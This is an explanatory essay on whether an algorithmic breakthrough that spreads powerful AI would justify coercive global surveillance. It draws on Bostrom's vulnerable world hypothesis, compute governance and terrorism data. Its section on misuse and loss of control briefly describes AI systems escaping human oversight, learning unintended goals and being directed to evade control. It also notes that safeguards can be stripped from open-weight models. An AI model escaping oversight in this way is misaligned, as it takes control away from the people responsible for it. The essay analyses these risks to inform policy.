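# Coercive global governance and the risk that an algorithmic breakthrough spreads powerful AI

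## Background: how AI is controlled today, and what makes governance centralised, coercive or global

Coercive global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) would be a regime with the power to watch, and if necessary stop, anyone anywhere who tries to build a dangerous AI system. No such regime exists. The case for one starts from a scenario in which a researcher publishes a new training method, and within weeks half a dozen people with a rack of second-hand gaming cards can produce a model that today takes a data centre the size of several football fields. Suppose the model can also help its owner kill a great many people, for example by guiding the construction of a pathogen. Governments could leave the method alone and hope that none of the thousands of groups now able to use it does so for that purpose. Or they could try to make sure, which would require monitoring an enormous number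 of privately owned computers in every country, including the countries that object. Both options look terrible, and much of the dispute is over whether they could really become the only two.

### How developers train and run a model

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, with connections of varying strength between them. Each strength is a number called a weight, and training sets the weights. The training program gives the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word missing, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode grammar, facts, programming and much else that nobody wrote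 in by hand. Developers follow this first stage, called pre-training, with further rounds that fit the model to particular tasks.

The computing power used for AI is called compute, and frontier systems (the most capable at a given time) need a lot of it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The chips have to exchange intermediate results during training, so developers pack them close together and connect them with very fast networking. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 20,000 chips that draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It also reports that the compute used for notable models had doubled about every six months since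 2010. Chips improved much more slowly, so developers made up the difference by buying more of them, and at the time even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders.

Engineers call running a finished model inference. The model's weights are a file, and anyone who has it can load it onto some chips, feed in a question and get an answer. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues guessed that one copy of a frontier model might need only a few dozen chips. Serving millions of customers still takes data centres full of hardware, but an attacker wouldn't need to do that.

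Because making a model costs much more than using one, it matters a great deal who holds the weights. Some developers keep them private and let customers send questions over the internet. Others publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues note that publication lets researchers examine a model properly and lets people with little money adapt it, for instance to a language that the big companies neglect. But a developer cannot recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards that made the original model refuse harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests.

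Developers can also copy a model's abilities cheaply without copying its file. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers did this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because the method needs a teacher, it cannot push past the frontier on its own, but it can help others catch up, even with models whose owners never released the weights. Scarce chips therefore limit who can create a new capability much more than who can acquire it afterwards.

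### Chips as the point of control

Building a model takes data, algorithms and compute. It also takes skilled people, but governments in free countries have few acceptable ways to restrict access to them. Data and algorithms are information, which can be copied at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed. A published training method would presumably be as hard to restrict.

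Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make chips governable. A large cluster is detectable because it needs a very big building and as much electricity as a small town. Access is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. The supply chain is extremely narrow. When the paper was written, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. Nvidia, which designs chips, had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips.

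Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, though its records do not capture every chip. The companies that build the best-known models often rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Its median estimates for five frontier developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that expresses every chip as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 16 million were then in operation worldwide. If those figures are about right, a government that monitored only these developers would miss most of the chips, so it would do better to monitor the chips'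 owners as well.

Even so, compulsion falls on only a few companies, which have registered addresses, lawyers and conspicuous electricity bills. Existing measures such as export controls on advanced chips depend on the targets being few and easy to find. Sastry and colleagues propose, as one guardrail, that governments leave small-scale compute unregulated, partly to protect privacy. Under this arrangement, a few firms accept scrutiny so that everyone else's computing can stay private. It works only while nobody can do anything catastrophic with a small amount of compute. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress, and narrow models that are dangerous despite using little compute, among the ways the approach could fail.

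Some engineers are trying to avoid the need for one big data centre by spreading a training run over many places. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two versions that policy discussions tend to confuse. Distributed training splits a run among several clusters, whereas decentralised training uses hardware contributed by a community. Either could make runs harder to detect and shut down. For example, a developer might divide a run among several cloud providers so that each piece stays below the size that the providers must report by law. Decentralised training is harder to regulate than distributed training because there may be no single operator to order to stop.

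*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) tries to remove the bottleneck. Its premise is that networks of small actors could train capable models without a central facility if engineers can break training into pieces that consumer machines can handle, though this condition may be hard to meet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says it is unclear how far such methods can keep up with the frontier, but warns that if they continue to scale, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. It also reports an objection to governing compute from the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing". To govern it as a general capability, he says, a state would have to control all distributed computing, which he considers at best unrealistic.

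An algorithmic breakthrough, as meant here, is a discovery that sharply and suddenly cuts the compute needed for a given capability. None of this qualifies yet. Spreading a training run over a thousand basements does not by itself reduce the computation required, so Kryś and colleagues hold that export controls remain relevant. A breakthrough would reduce it, so the six people in the opening example wouldn't need a thousand basements, and no supplier or landlord would have reason to notice them.

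### Centralised, coercive, global

A proposal for controlling AI can be centralised, coercive or global without being the other two, but people who debate such proposals often use the three words interchangeably.

Governance is centralised when few people or bodies make the decisions. At CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, for example, member states pool their money and one organisation decides what the accelerators do. No one forces a country to join, and most have not. Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI "megaproject" among the things governments could do with compute, and such a project could also be voluntary.

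Coercive governance compels compliance, by punishment or by physically preventing the forbidden act. A national surveillance state such as East Germany coerced its own population but had no authority over how France or Brazil treated theirs. It was highly centralised at home, but it was one government among many and decided very little for the others. Ordinary laws are coercive too, including speed limits and requirements that data-centre owners report large training runs. Calling a policy coercive is therefore not very informative without also stating whom it compels, how many of them there are, and what happens to those who refuse.

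Governance is global when no state is exempt. Every member of the United Nations has joined the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, but the convention has no police, and any party can leave by giving notice. A treaty that allows this covers every state only as long as every state wishes to stay. Guaranteeing that it will always cover them requires someone to prevent states from leaving, which makes global governance coercive towards governments as well as citizens.

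Most real proposals have some of these features but not all. Export controls compel the exporter but bind only some states. Sastry and colleagues also discuss multiparty control over risky training runs, in which no single party could approve a run alone. This would compel developers but divide the decision among several parties. The regime in the opening example has to be coercive, because its purpose is to stop people who would not stop by choice, and global, because the six people could move to any exempt country. It is less obvious that it must also be centralised, since several great powers could in principle each enforce the same prohibition in their own region, with no world authority above them.

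### Misuse and loss of control

The catastrophe that such a regime is supposed to prevent could come about through misuse or loss of control. In misuse, an AI system helps a person who wants to do harm. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, they say, a system must be capable of undermining human control, have some propensity to use that capability, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some take human extinction seriously as an outcome, and others think the scenario implausible.

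The propensity need not involve malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a goal that produced the intended behaviour during training but not after the coin moved. People who expect loss of control worry about a similar mismatch in a far more capable system with access to money and networks.

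The two routes overlap, because someone can direct a system to escape oversight. Bengio and colleagues mention malicious intent and the sincere belief that humans should have less control over AI as motives.

The argument for a coercive global regime rests mainly on the risk that some people would misuse powerful AI if they had it, and its remedy is to watch people. The argument extends to loss of control only if anybody can build an uncontrollable model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) counts the ability to evade human control among the dangerous capabilities that may spread as training gets cheaper, and raises the possibility that models of a given performance could turn out "inherently uncontrollable". If thousands of groups could build such a model, carelessness in one of them could cause the kind of harm that malice causes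 in the misuse case. A government could respond to loss of control at a single rich company by supervising that company, and watching everybody else's computers would not help.

### The argument in six premises

The argument below combines steps that different writers have taken separately, and no single author has defended it in exactly this form. Its conclusion, that the world should build an authority able to monitor and coerce almost everyone, depends on all six premises.

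1. An algorithmic breakthrough would put a dangerous AI capability within the reach of a very large number of actors.
2. Attack would beat defence, so that causing catastrophic harm with this capability would cost much less than preventing or repairing it.
3. Some of the actors who could attack would do so.
4. Societies would not manage to adapt before the attacks came.
5. Only near-total monitoring, enforced in every state, would be enough to stop them.
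6. The harm that the regime averted would outweigh the costs and dangers of the regime itself.

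## The vulnerable world argument, and whether someone would use the capability

Much of this argument comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a philosophy paper about technology in general, with rather little about AI. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and it can't put a ball back once it has drawn it.

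### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later worked out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery.

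Szilard's first thought would be to keep the discovery secret. But other physicists will go on publishing unless he tells them why they should stop, and telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he recruits Einstein and they write to President Roosevelt, as they did in real life, and Roosevelt manages to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Universities then have to close their physics departments. The expelled students and professors wonder what the secret could be, and some figure it out. One tells a colleague to impress him, and another publishes it because he thinks the ban is wrong. Physicists abroad make the discovery independently.

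The government could restrict the materials instead. Civilisation can't function without metal, so the targets would be glass and batteries. Officials can confiscate window panes, but broken glass is everywhere, and some people will have hidden their batteries. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and curious people destroy one city after another. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, the survivors abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live with informants, police raids and on-the-spot execution for possessing banned objects. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble one. Even then the knowledge survives, and it becomes dangerous again once somebody relearns how to make sheet glass.

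Nobody in this story is especially foolish, and each measure is roughly what a sensible government would try. This did not happen in reality because bombs happen to be difficult to make, which is a result of physics rather than policy. Bostrom stipulates that the ingredients are everywhere and that no defence exists, so the story can show how bad such a technology would be, but not that any real technology is like it.

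### What the hypothesis says

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's more careful wording is that continued technological development will at some point yield capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By this condition he means a world order with three features.

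- States have limited capacity for preventive policing, meaning the ability to stop a forbidden act before someone carries it out. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital national security interests are at stake.
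- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The word "semi-anarchic" refers to individuals as well as states. People commit murder even in well-run countries that try hard to prevent it. Societies survive this because a murderer can usually kill only a few people.

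Bostrom also specifies how bad an event must be to count as devastation. It must do at least as much harm as killing 15 per cent of humanity, or as cutting world GDP by more than half for over ten years. Fifteen per cent of today's roughly eight billion people is about 1.2 billion. As a share of population, Bostrom notes, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he is asking what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic surveillance or world government. He thinks that even people who value privacy or national sovereignty very highly would give some of it up to avoid a nuclear holocaust.

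Easy nukes illustrate what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be to use, which Bostrom shows with two examples. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Terrorism would become much more frightening, but most cities would probably survive, so this may not count as a civilisational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same five people work for a year and produce a pathogen that can kill billions after release at a single point. One success anywhere is then enough, and Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. Much of the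 later argument depends on how many successes are needed to cause such devastation.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, have the means to cause devastation and face incentives to use them. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missiles are hard to detect, so that whoever strikes first survives more or less intact. Ordinary fear would be enough to prompt an attack, and watching private citizens would not help much. Bostrom names AI as a possible black ball under this type, in a list of possible future first-strike technologies that also includes biological weapons and swarms of killer drones, and in a note about developers racing each other to build superintelligent machines. He does not present AI as an easy nuke, though later writers made that connection.

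### How Bostrom eliminates the milder responses

If the world is vulnerable, people could in principle stabilise it in four ways: by no longer developing the technology, having less varied motives, policing much better, or governing globally. Bostrom thinks the first two offer only limited protection.

Giving up technological development altogether would require nearly everyone to stop inventing things, and Bostrom considers the permanent stagnation that would follow an existential catastrophe in itself. Giving up particular lines of research is more reasonable. For instance, he would discourage work on laser separation of uranium isotopes, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy isn't worth making nuclear weapons easier to build. He also wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones they protect against, which he calls differential technological development. But a head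 start is of little use if the protection is much harder to invent than the weapon, or if destruction remains easier than protection however far technology advances.

Changing people's preferences might help in a Type-2a case, where making a few governments more peaceful could be enough. In a Type-1 case, the preferences of nearly every member of the apocalyptic residual would have to change, and Bostrom finds it hard to imagine anything short of re-engineering human nature that could achieve this.

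He also argues that secrecy delays the spread of an idea but cannot stop other people from coming up with it themselves. Control of materials works only against threats that need rare ingredients. Deterrence fails because the residual consists of people who don't mind being caught or killed. Caution and risk assessment help only if they lead someone to take one of the other measures.

That leaves extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong governance between them. Addressing some vulnerabilities requires both, because individuals can act dangerously in private and a government may refuse to stop them, perhaps out of respect for their privacy. Bostrom sketches one form the policing might take, in which everyone wears a surveillance device around their neck.

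Bostrom asks which measures would give civilisation a *general* ability to survive black balls, including ones nobody has imagined, and he rejects each mild response because some possible black ball would defeat it. That does not mean mild responses would fail against a particular technology. Closer monitoring of a few DNA synthesis companies might be adequate for a given biological threat, and he recommends measures of that kind as a prudent place to begin. Anyone who wants to use his argument to justify policing AI would also have to show that secrecy, control of materials and protective inventions cannot handle AI.

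Bostrom also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes that the possibility of a black ball is one reason for more surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says both have serious drawbacks, such as helping despots, and declines to say whether the benefits outweigh them.

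### Which premises are his

Bostrom's paper supports only some of the six premises. He argues directly for premise 3 (some of those who could attack would do so), and premise 5 (only near-total monitoring in every state would suffice) is close to his conclusion about Type-1 vulnerabilities. He argues only partly for premise 4 (adaptation would come too late). He says that institutions take years to build and that the warning might be very short, but he does not examine how a society might adapt to a dangerous technology while leaving it in private hands. Premise 2 (attack would beat defence) is part of what he means by a vulnerability, since a period of vulnerability ends once protective technology makes the harm reasonably affordable to stop. He therefore assumes premise 2 in his examples and does not try to establish it for any real technology. He declines to assert premise 6, that the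 harm averted would outweigh the drawbacks of the regime.

Premise 1, about an algorithmic breakthrough, comes from people who write about AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for instance, lists the spread of powerful AI to terrorists and rogue states among the factors that worsen catastrophic risk. It adds that an AI system that is useless as a weapon may still be good at AI research. If many groups have such a system, many more groups can work at the frontier, which makes a coordinated pause harder to arrange. Bostrom's bombs, made from a piece of glass and a battery, don't pose this second risk because they can't help anyone invent a better bomb.

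*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) takes the spread of AI seriously but disputes that Bostrom's picture fits it. The paper also uses the nuclear bomb as its organising metaphor, but argues that the metaphor suits a centralised national project better than it suits proliferation. A country either has the bomb or it doesn't, whereas risky AI capabilities would spread from the major laboratories by several routes at once. The paper accepts that regulators would find this spread hard to see or control, but still argues that it is unlikely to lead to a vulnerable world of the easy-nukes kind. This is plausible as an account of gradual diffusion. After a sudden breakthrough, however, diffusion would not be gradual, so the objection bears mainly on how likely premise 1 is, and has less force if the breakthrough happens.

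### One in a million

Bostrom's case for premise 3 is close to a statistical truism. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, so among enough people, somebody will want to. The motive might be ideology, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million plausibly can't be deterred by any punishment. He offers no survey or crime statistics for this figure, so it is best treated as a guess that makes the reasoning definite.

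If *N* people have the capability and a fraction *p* of them would use it, the expected number of attackers is *N* × *p*. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about 1 − e^(−*Np*) when *p* is small. The table below uses one in a million for *p*, then repeats the calculation on the invented assumption that only one in a hundred willing people has the skill and patience to succeed.

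| People with the capability | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one | Expected successes, if 1 in 100 can finish | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 million | 100 | almost 100% | 1 | 63% |

With 1,000 capable actors, premise 3 is very probably false. With 100 million, it is nearly certain to be true if every willing person succeeds, and still more likely than not if 99 of every 100 fail. So premise 3 depends heavily on premise 1, because the chance that someone would use a dangerous AI rises with the number of people who have it.

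Both versions assume that the people with the capability are a random sample of humanity, which is doubtful. The first 1,000 people to acquire a new technique might be university researchers, with a lower rate of murderous intent than the general public, or they might be criminals who went looking for it. People also don't decide independently. Bostrom expects the idea to become much more salient everywhere after the first attack, so a rate estimated before any city has been destroyed may be far too low afterwards.

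### Whether willingness, competence and persistence occur together

To cause a catastrophe, a person has to want it, be able to do it, and keep going for as long as it takes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, zeal and a trained virologist, but it fell far short of the apocalypse its leader wanted. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes how that leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that he had to bring on the apocalypse himself. After he failed to win election to the Japanese parliament, the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a device for causing earthquakes. In March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. The cult had also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola under its virologist, Seiichi Endo, who had trained at Kyoto University, but those attempts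 failed.

The wider record also appears to show more failure than success. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains a database of attempts by non-state actors to acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Binder (2025) counts 593 events in it between 1990 and 2024, or about 17 a year worldwide. By START's tally, 308 of the plots failed or were abandoned, and 283 led to attacks. Even crude attacks count in such a tally. START (2025) finds that violent non-state actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely rare and limited to criminal activity involving insiders.

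The motive for such destruction is also rarer than it looks. Torres (2016) points out that most terrorists have goals that require humanity to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. This is a good reason to think few terrorists would seek extinction, but the argument is weaker for Bostrom's threshold, which is lower. A nationalist might destroy an enemy city without wanting to end civilisation, but a few hundred people like him, each with a different enemy, might devastate it. Someone could also release a pathogen in the mistaken belief that it would stay within one country.

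Kallenborn and Ackerman accept Bostrom's point about large numbers and regard it as almost certain that at least a handful of people would like to exterminate humanity. What reassures them is that such a project currently needs several people. A lone misanthrope may have a private delusion, but a group needs a shared ideology that calls for the end of the world, and there are few of those. They name three candidates:

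- Some religious and utopian groups think that this corrupt world must perish before a better one can begin. Only those who feel obliged to start the destruction themselves are dangerous, since the others are content to wait for it.
- Some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. A group called RISE planned to kill off the human race and repopulate the Earth with a small set of enlightened revolutionaries.
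- Strong negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering matters above all else, which could seem to recommend painless extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this view.

They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. They count only extinction or global collapse as existential harm, which is a stricter standard than Bostrom's, so their conclusion doesn't directly apply to an event that kills 15 per cent of humanity.

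This record reflects how often willingness, competence and persistence have coincided, so we can't infer from it that hardly anyone wants to commit such attacks. The history would look much the same if willing people were fairly common and nearly all of them were incompetent. The difference matters for AI because better tools would change little if attacks are rare for lack of willing people, but a tool that supplies competence would remove the main protection if they are rare for lack of competence.

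Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), argues that competence is the bottleneck. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has inside knowledge but also a commercial interest in people believing its products are powerful. He suggests that ability and murderous motive may be negatively correlated. A person who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose. Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, is a rare exception. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable AI model would break the correlation by coaching a disturbed loner through the work over weeks or months. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that language models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several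 relevant areas.

An obvious objection is that many terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei replies that if attacks are hard, only capable people will succeed at them, whatever the ability of those who would like to try. He points out that people without much skill do commit school shootings, which require very little. This is decent evidence that more people are willing to kill strangers than the record of sophisticated attacks suggests. It is weaker evidence about willingness to kill millions, because a school shooter typically has a particular place and particular people in mind.

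AI could also weaken the protection that Kallenborn and Ackerman rely on, which is that would-be destroyers must form groups because no single person has all the skills. If a model can do the part that Aum's virologist could not, a misanthrope no longer has to recruit anybody, and the small number of ideologies that recommend extinction stops mattering. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves name AI among the developments that could lower the barriers considerably, and they say that terrorists would be more likely to acquire a superintelligent system if creating one took only a laptop and a connection to the cloud.

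Persistence is harder to supply. Amodei discusses it as part of what he calls the best objection to his own view, one he says he has rarely seen anyone raise. The objection is that a biological attack is reasonably likely to infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have, and is hard to aim at chosen victims. It may also take months of work, and most disturbed individuals lack that much patience even with expert help. Amodei replies that motives change unpredictably and that ideological terrorists can be patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but thinks the risk is serious over a few years and millions of people.

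His reply is evidence that the chance is not zero, but it does not establish how large the chance is, and the evidence on that is very thin. A model that writes the protocol does not necessarily give its user the manual skill to carry it out or the will to continue after repeated failures. But if a breakthrough put such a model on 100 million computers, a great many users could lack that skill or will and some might still succeed. Premise 3 therefore looks plausible for a capability that tens of millions of people have and that one person can use with modest effort. It looks weak for a capability that still requires a team, a laboratory and a year, unless a single success would be enough to cause devastation.

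### Why a smaller residual might not help much

If the danger comes from a few people, a natural response is to reduce their number, for example through better mental health care or by drawing people out of violent movements. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, which is counterintuitive because halving the number of attackers would seem to halve the danger.

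His reason is that nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. Devastation means 1.2 billion deaths, which would take 1,200 attackers if each can kill a million people, 120 if each can kill ten million, 12 if each can kill a hundred million, and one or two if each can kill a billion. Bostrom considers these possibilities very roughly equally likely. Suppose the residual contains 1,000 people with the capability and an intervention cuts it to 500. The intervention prevents devastation only if the number of attackers required lies between 500 and 1,000. It makes no difference if 12 are enough, because 500 remain, or if 1,200 are needed, because there were only 1,000 to begin with.

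The figures assume that the probability is spread evenly over orders of magnitude. Halving a number reduces it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number of attackers required could be anything from 1 to 1,000, a range of three orders of magnitude, then halving a residual of 1,000 removes 0.3 out of 3, or 10 per cent of the risk. If the range is six orders of magnitude and the residual is correspondingly larger, halving the residual removes 5 per cent.

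This holds only when the residual is large to begin with. If 1,000 people have the capability and the expected number of attackers is 0.001, halving the rate of willingness halves the risk, from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Bostrom allows for something like this when he says screening laboratory staff could make a meaningful difference in the first few years of a dangerous biological technique, while only specialists can use it.

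The same arithmetic applies to nonproliferation, or policy that tries to keep a capability from most actors. Once 100 million people have a capability, denying it to half of them would only halve the expected number of attackers, as would halving the number of people willing to attack. Limiting it to 1,000 people would cut the expected number by a factor of 100,000. Restricting access therefore helps mainly if it happens early, which is one reason the speed of a breakthrough matters so much.

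### Whether the world has been getting more vulnerable

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that there is a trend to worry about. In a 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that Bostrom does not claim that the world is vulnerable, but that many people in technology say it is becoming so, because guns, bombs, poisons, germs and computer hacking supposedly let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson has yet to see a data series that shows this trend for any of these harms.

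He quotes two people in support. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on his paper, plotted a standard index of weapon lethality, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. When Sandberg divided the index by cost, however, the AK-47 rifle and the nuclear bomb scored about the same, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

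A flat record of how many people one person could kill is a real difficulty for anyone who says that technology steadily hands destructive power to individuals. It is less of a difficulty for Bostrom, because his hypothesis is about a future draw from the urn. In the world of easy nukes, the number would have stayed flat for centuries until the week Szilard's secret got out, so a flat record cannot rule out a sudden jump. But if the record does not count against the hypothesis, it cannot do much to support it either. The probability then depends on judgements about particular technologies, such as whether a pathogen that copies itself is an exception to Sandberg's rule about large support teams.

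The cost comparison has another weakness. A reader commenting on Hanson's post pointed out, with the Soviet nuclear arsenal in mind, that thieves don't pay to develop what they steal. Likewise, people who download an open-weight model pay nothing towards its training. Damage per dollar is therefore a poor guide to what small actors can do when someone else has already paid for development.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", a lawyers' warning against basing general rules on extreme examples, which he thinks applies to future policy too. One unlikely catastrophe may be a reason for more governance and an equally unlikely one a reason for less, with no good way to weigh them against each other. Bostrom's rule that the case for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable doesn't solve this problem, because nobody has a trustworthy estimate of that probability.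 For AI, however, researchers can measure part of what Hanson asks for, which is how quickly a given capability becomes cheaper to obtain.

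## How an algorithmic breakthrough would spread powerful AI

Premise 1 claims both that researchers might suddenly find a much cheaper way to train AI and that a great many people would get dangerous AI as a result. Dangerous AI could spread that widely without such a breakthrough, because AI capabilities already spread in other ways, some of them quick.

### Six routes from one developer to many

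Suppose one company has trained a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen. The table lists ways somebody else might get the same capability, and what a government would notice if it relied on monitoring large clusters of chips.

| Route | What the newcomer needs | What the government could see |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic breakthrough | The new method and a few chips | Perhaps the experiments behind the discovery, but not the small training runs that follow |
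| Steady efficiency gains | Up-to-date methods and some patience | Training runs, until they shrink below the reporting threshold |
| Cheaper chips | Less money for the same computation | Chip sales and clusters, though there are more of them every year |
| Open release | A download and hardware to run it | The original training run, but not the downloads |
| Theft of weights | A successful break-in or a dishonest employee | The original training run, but not the copying |
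| Distillation | A stronger model's answers and a modest training run | The teacher's training run, but often not the student's |

Monitoring compute can directly detect newcomers who have to run a large computation. It also helps indirectly against open release, theft and distillation, because someone first had to train the original model on a big cluster. A government that knows which company did so can order it to guard the weights, forbid it to publish them, or require it to watch for customers who send suspiciously many queries. A breakthrough would undermine both uses of monitoring, because newcomers could train their own models from scratch on unmonitored hardware.

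Steady efficiency gains eventually have the same result, but officials get some warning. If a training run that took 10,000 chips last year takes 3,000 this year, they can lower the size above which developers must report a run. Each reduction covers more harmless developers, eventually including ordinary businesses and university departments. After a breakthrough, officials would have to go from supervising a few companies to supervising almost everyone, without years to adjust.

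Some dangerous models may never need much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, and Pilz and colleagues point out that this was roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year. They think similar biological design tools could help people develop weapons. Kembery's *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) treats small models as a separate way around compute thresholds. For a tool like AlphaFold, premise 1 could be true without further progress in algorithms.

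### Why large investors usually get there first

Pilz and colleagues describe the falling cost of AI with a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in training compute. The price performance of chips, fₕ, determines how many operations *b* the money buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms, fₐ, determines what performance *p* the developer gets out of those operations:

*b* = fₕ(*i*)

*p* = fₐ(*b*) = fₐ(fₕ(*i*))

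Cheaper chips raise fₕ and better algorithms raise fₐ. A breakthrough is a sudden jump in fₐ. For example, training a program to classify pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price performance of AI chips was doubling about every two years, which explains a factor of four, so most of the 200-fold fall in cost presumably came from better algorithms.

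An improvement in either function lowers the cost of a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and raises the performance a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. If a new method makes training ten times more efficient, a company with $50 million can build what used to take $500 million, and a company with $500 million can build what used to take $5 billion. Nobody has seen a model like the richer company's before. If it can do something dangerous that earlier models couldn't, the richer company will have that capability first, and the poorer one will have to wait for further improvements.

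This lead tends to last, because the same discoveries help everyone. Leaders have also widened it by spending more. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. They keep their best methods private, too. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. A breakthrough inside such a company would therefore spread only when somebody leaked it, took it to a new job or discovered it independently.

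So even after a breakthrough, six people with a rack of gaming graphics cards would not have the best AI in the world. This is reassuring only if whoever has the best AI can use it to stop those six people. Pilz and colleagues describe several situations in which having the best AI might not be enough.

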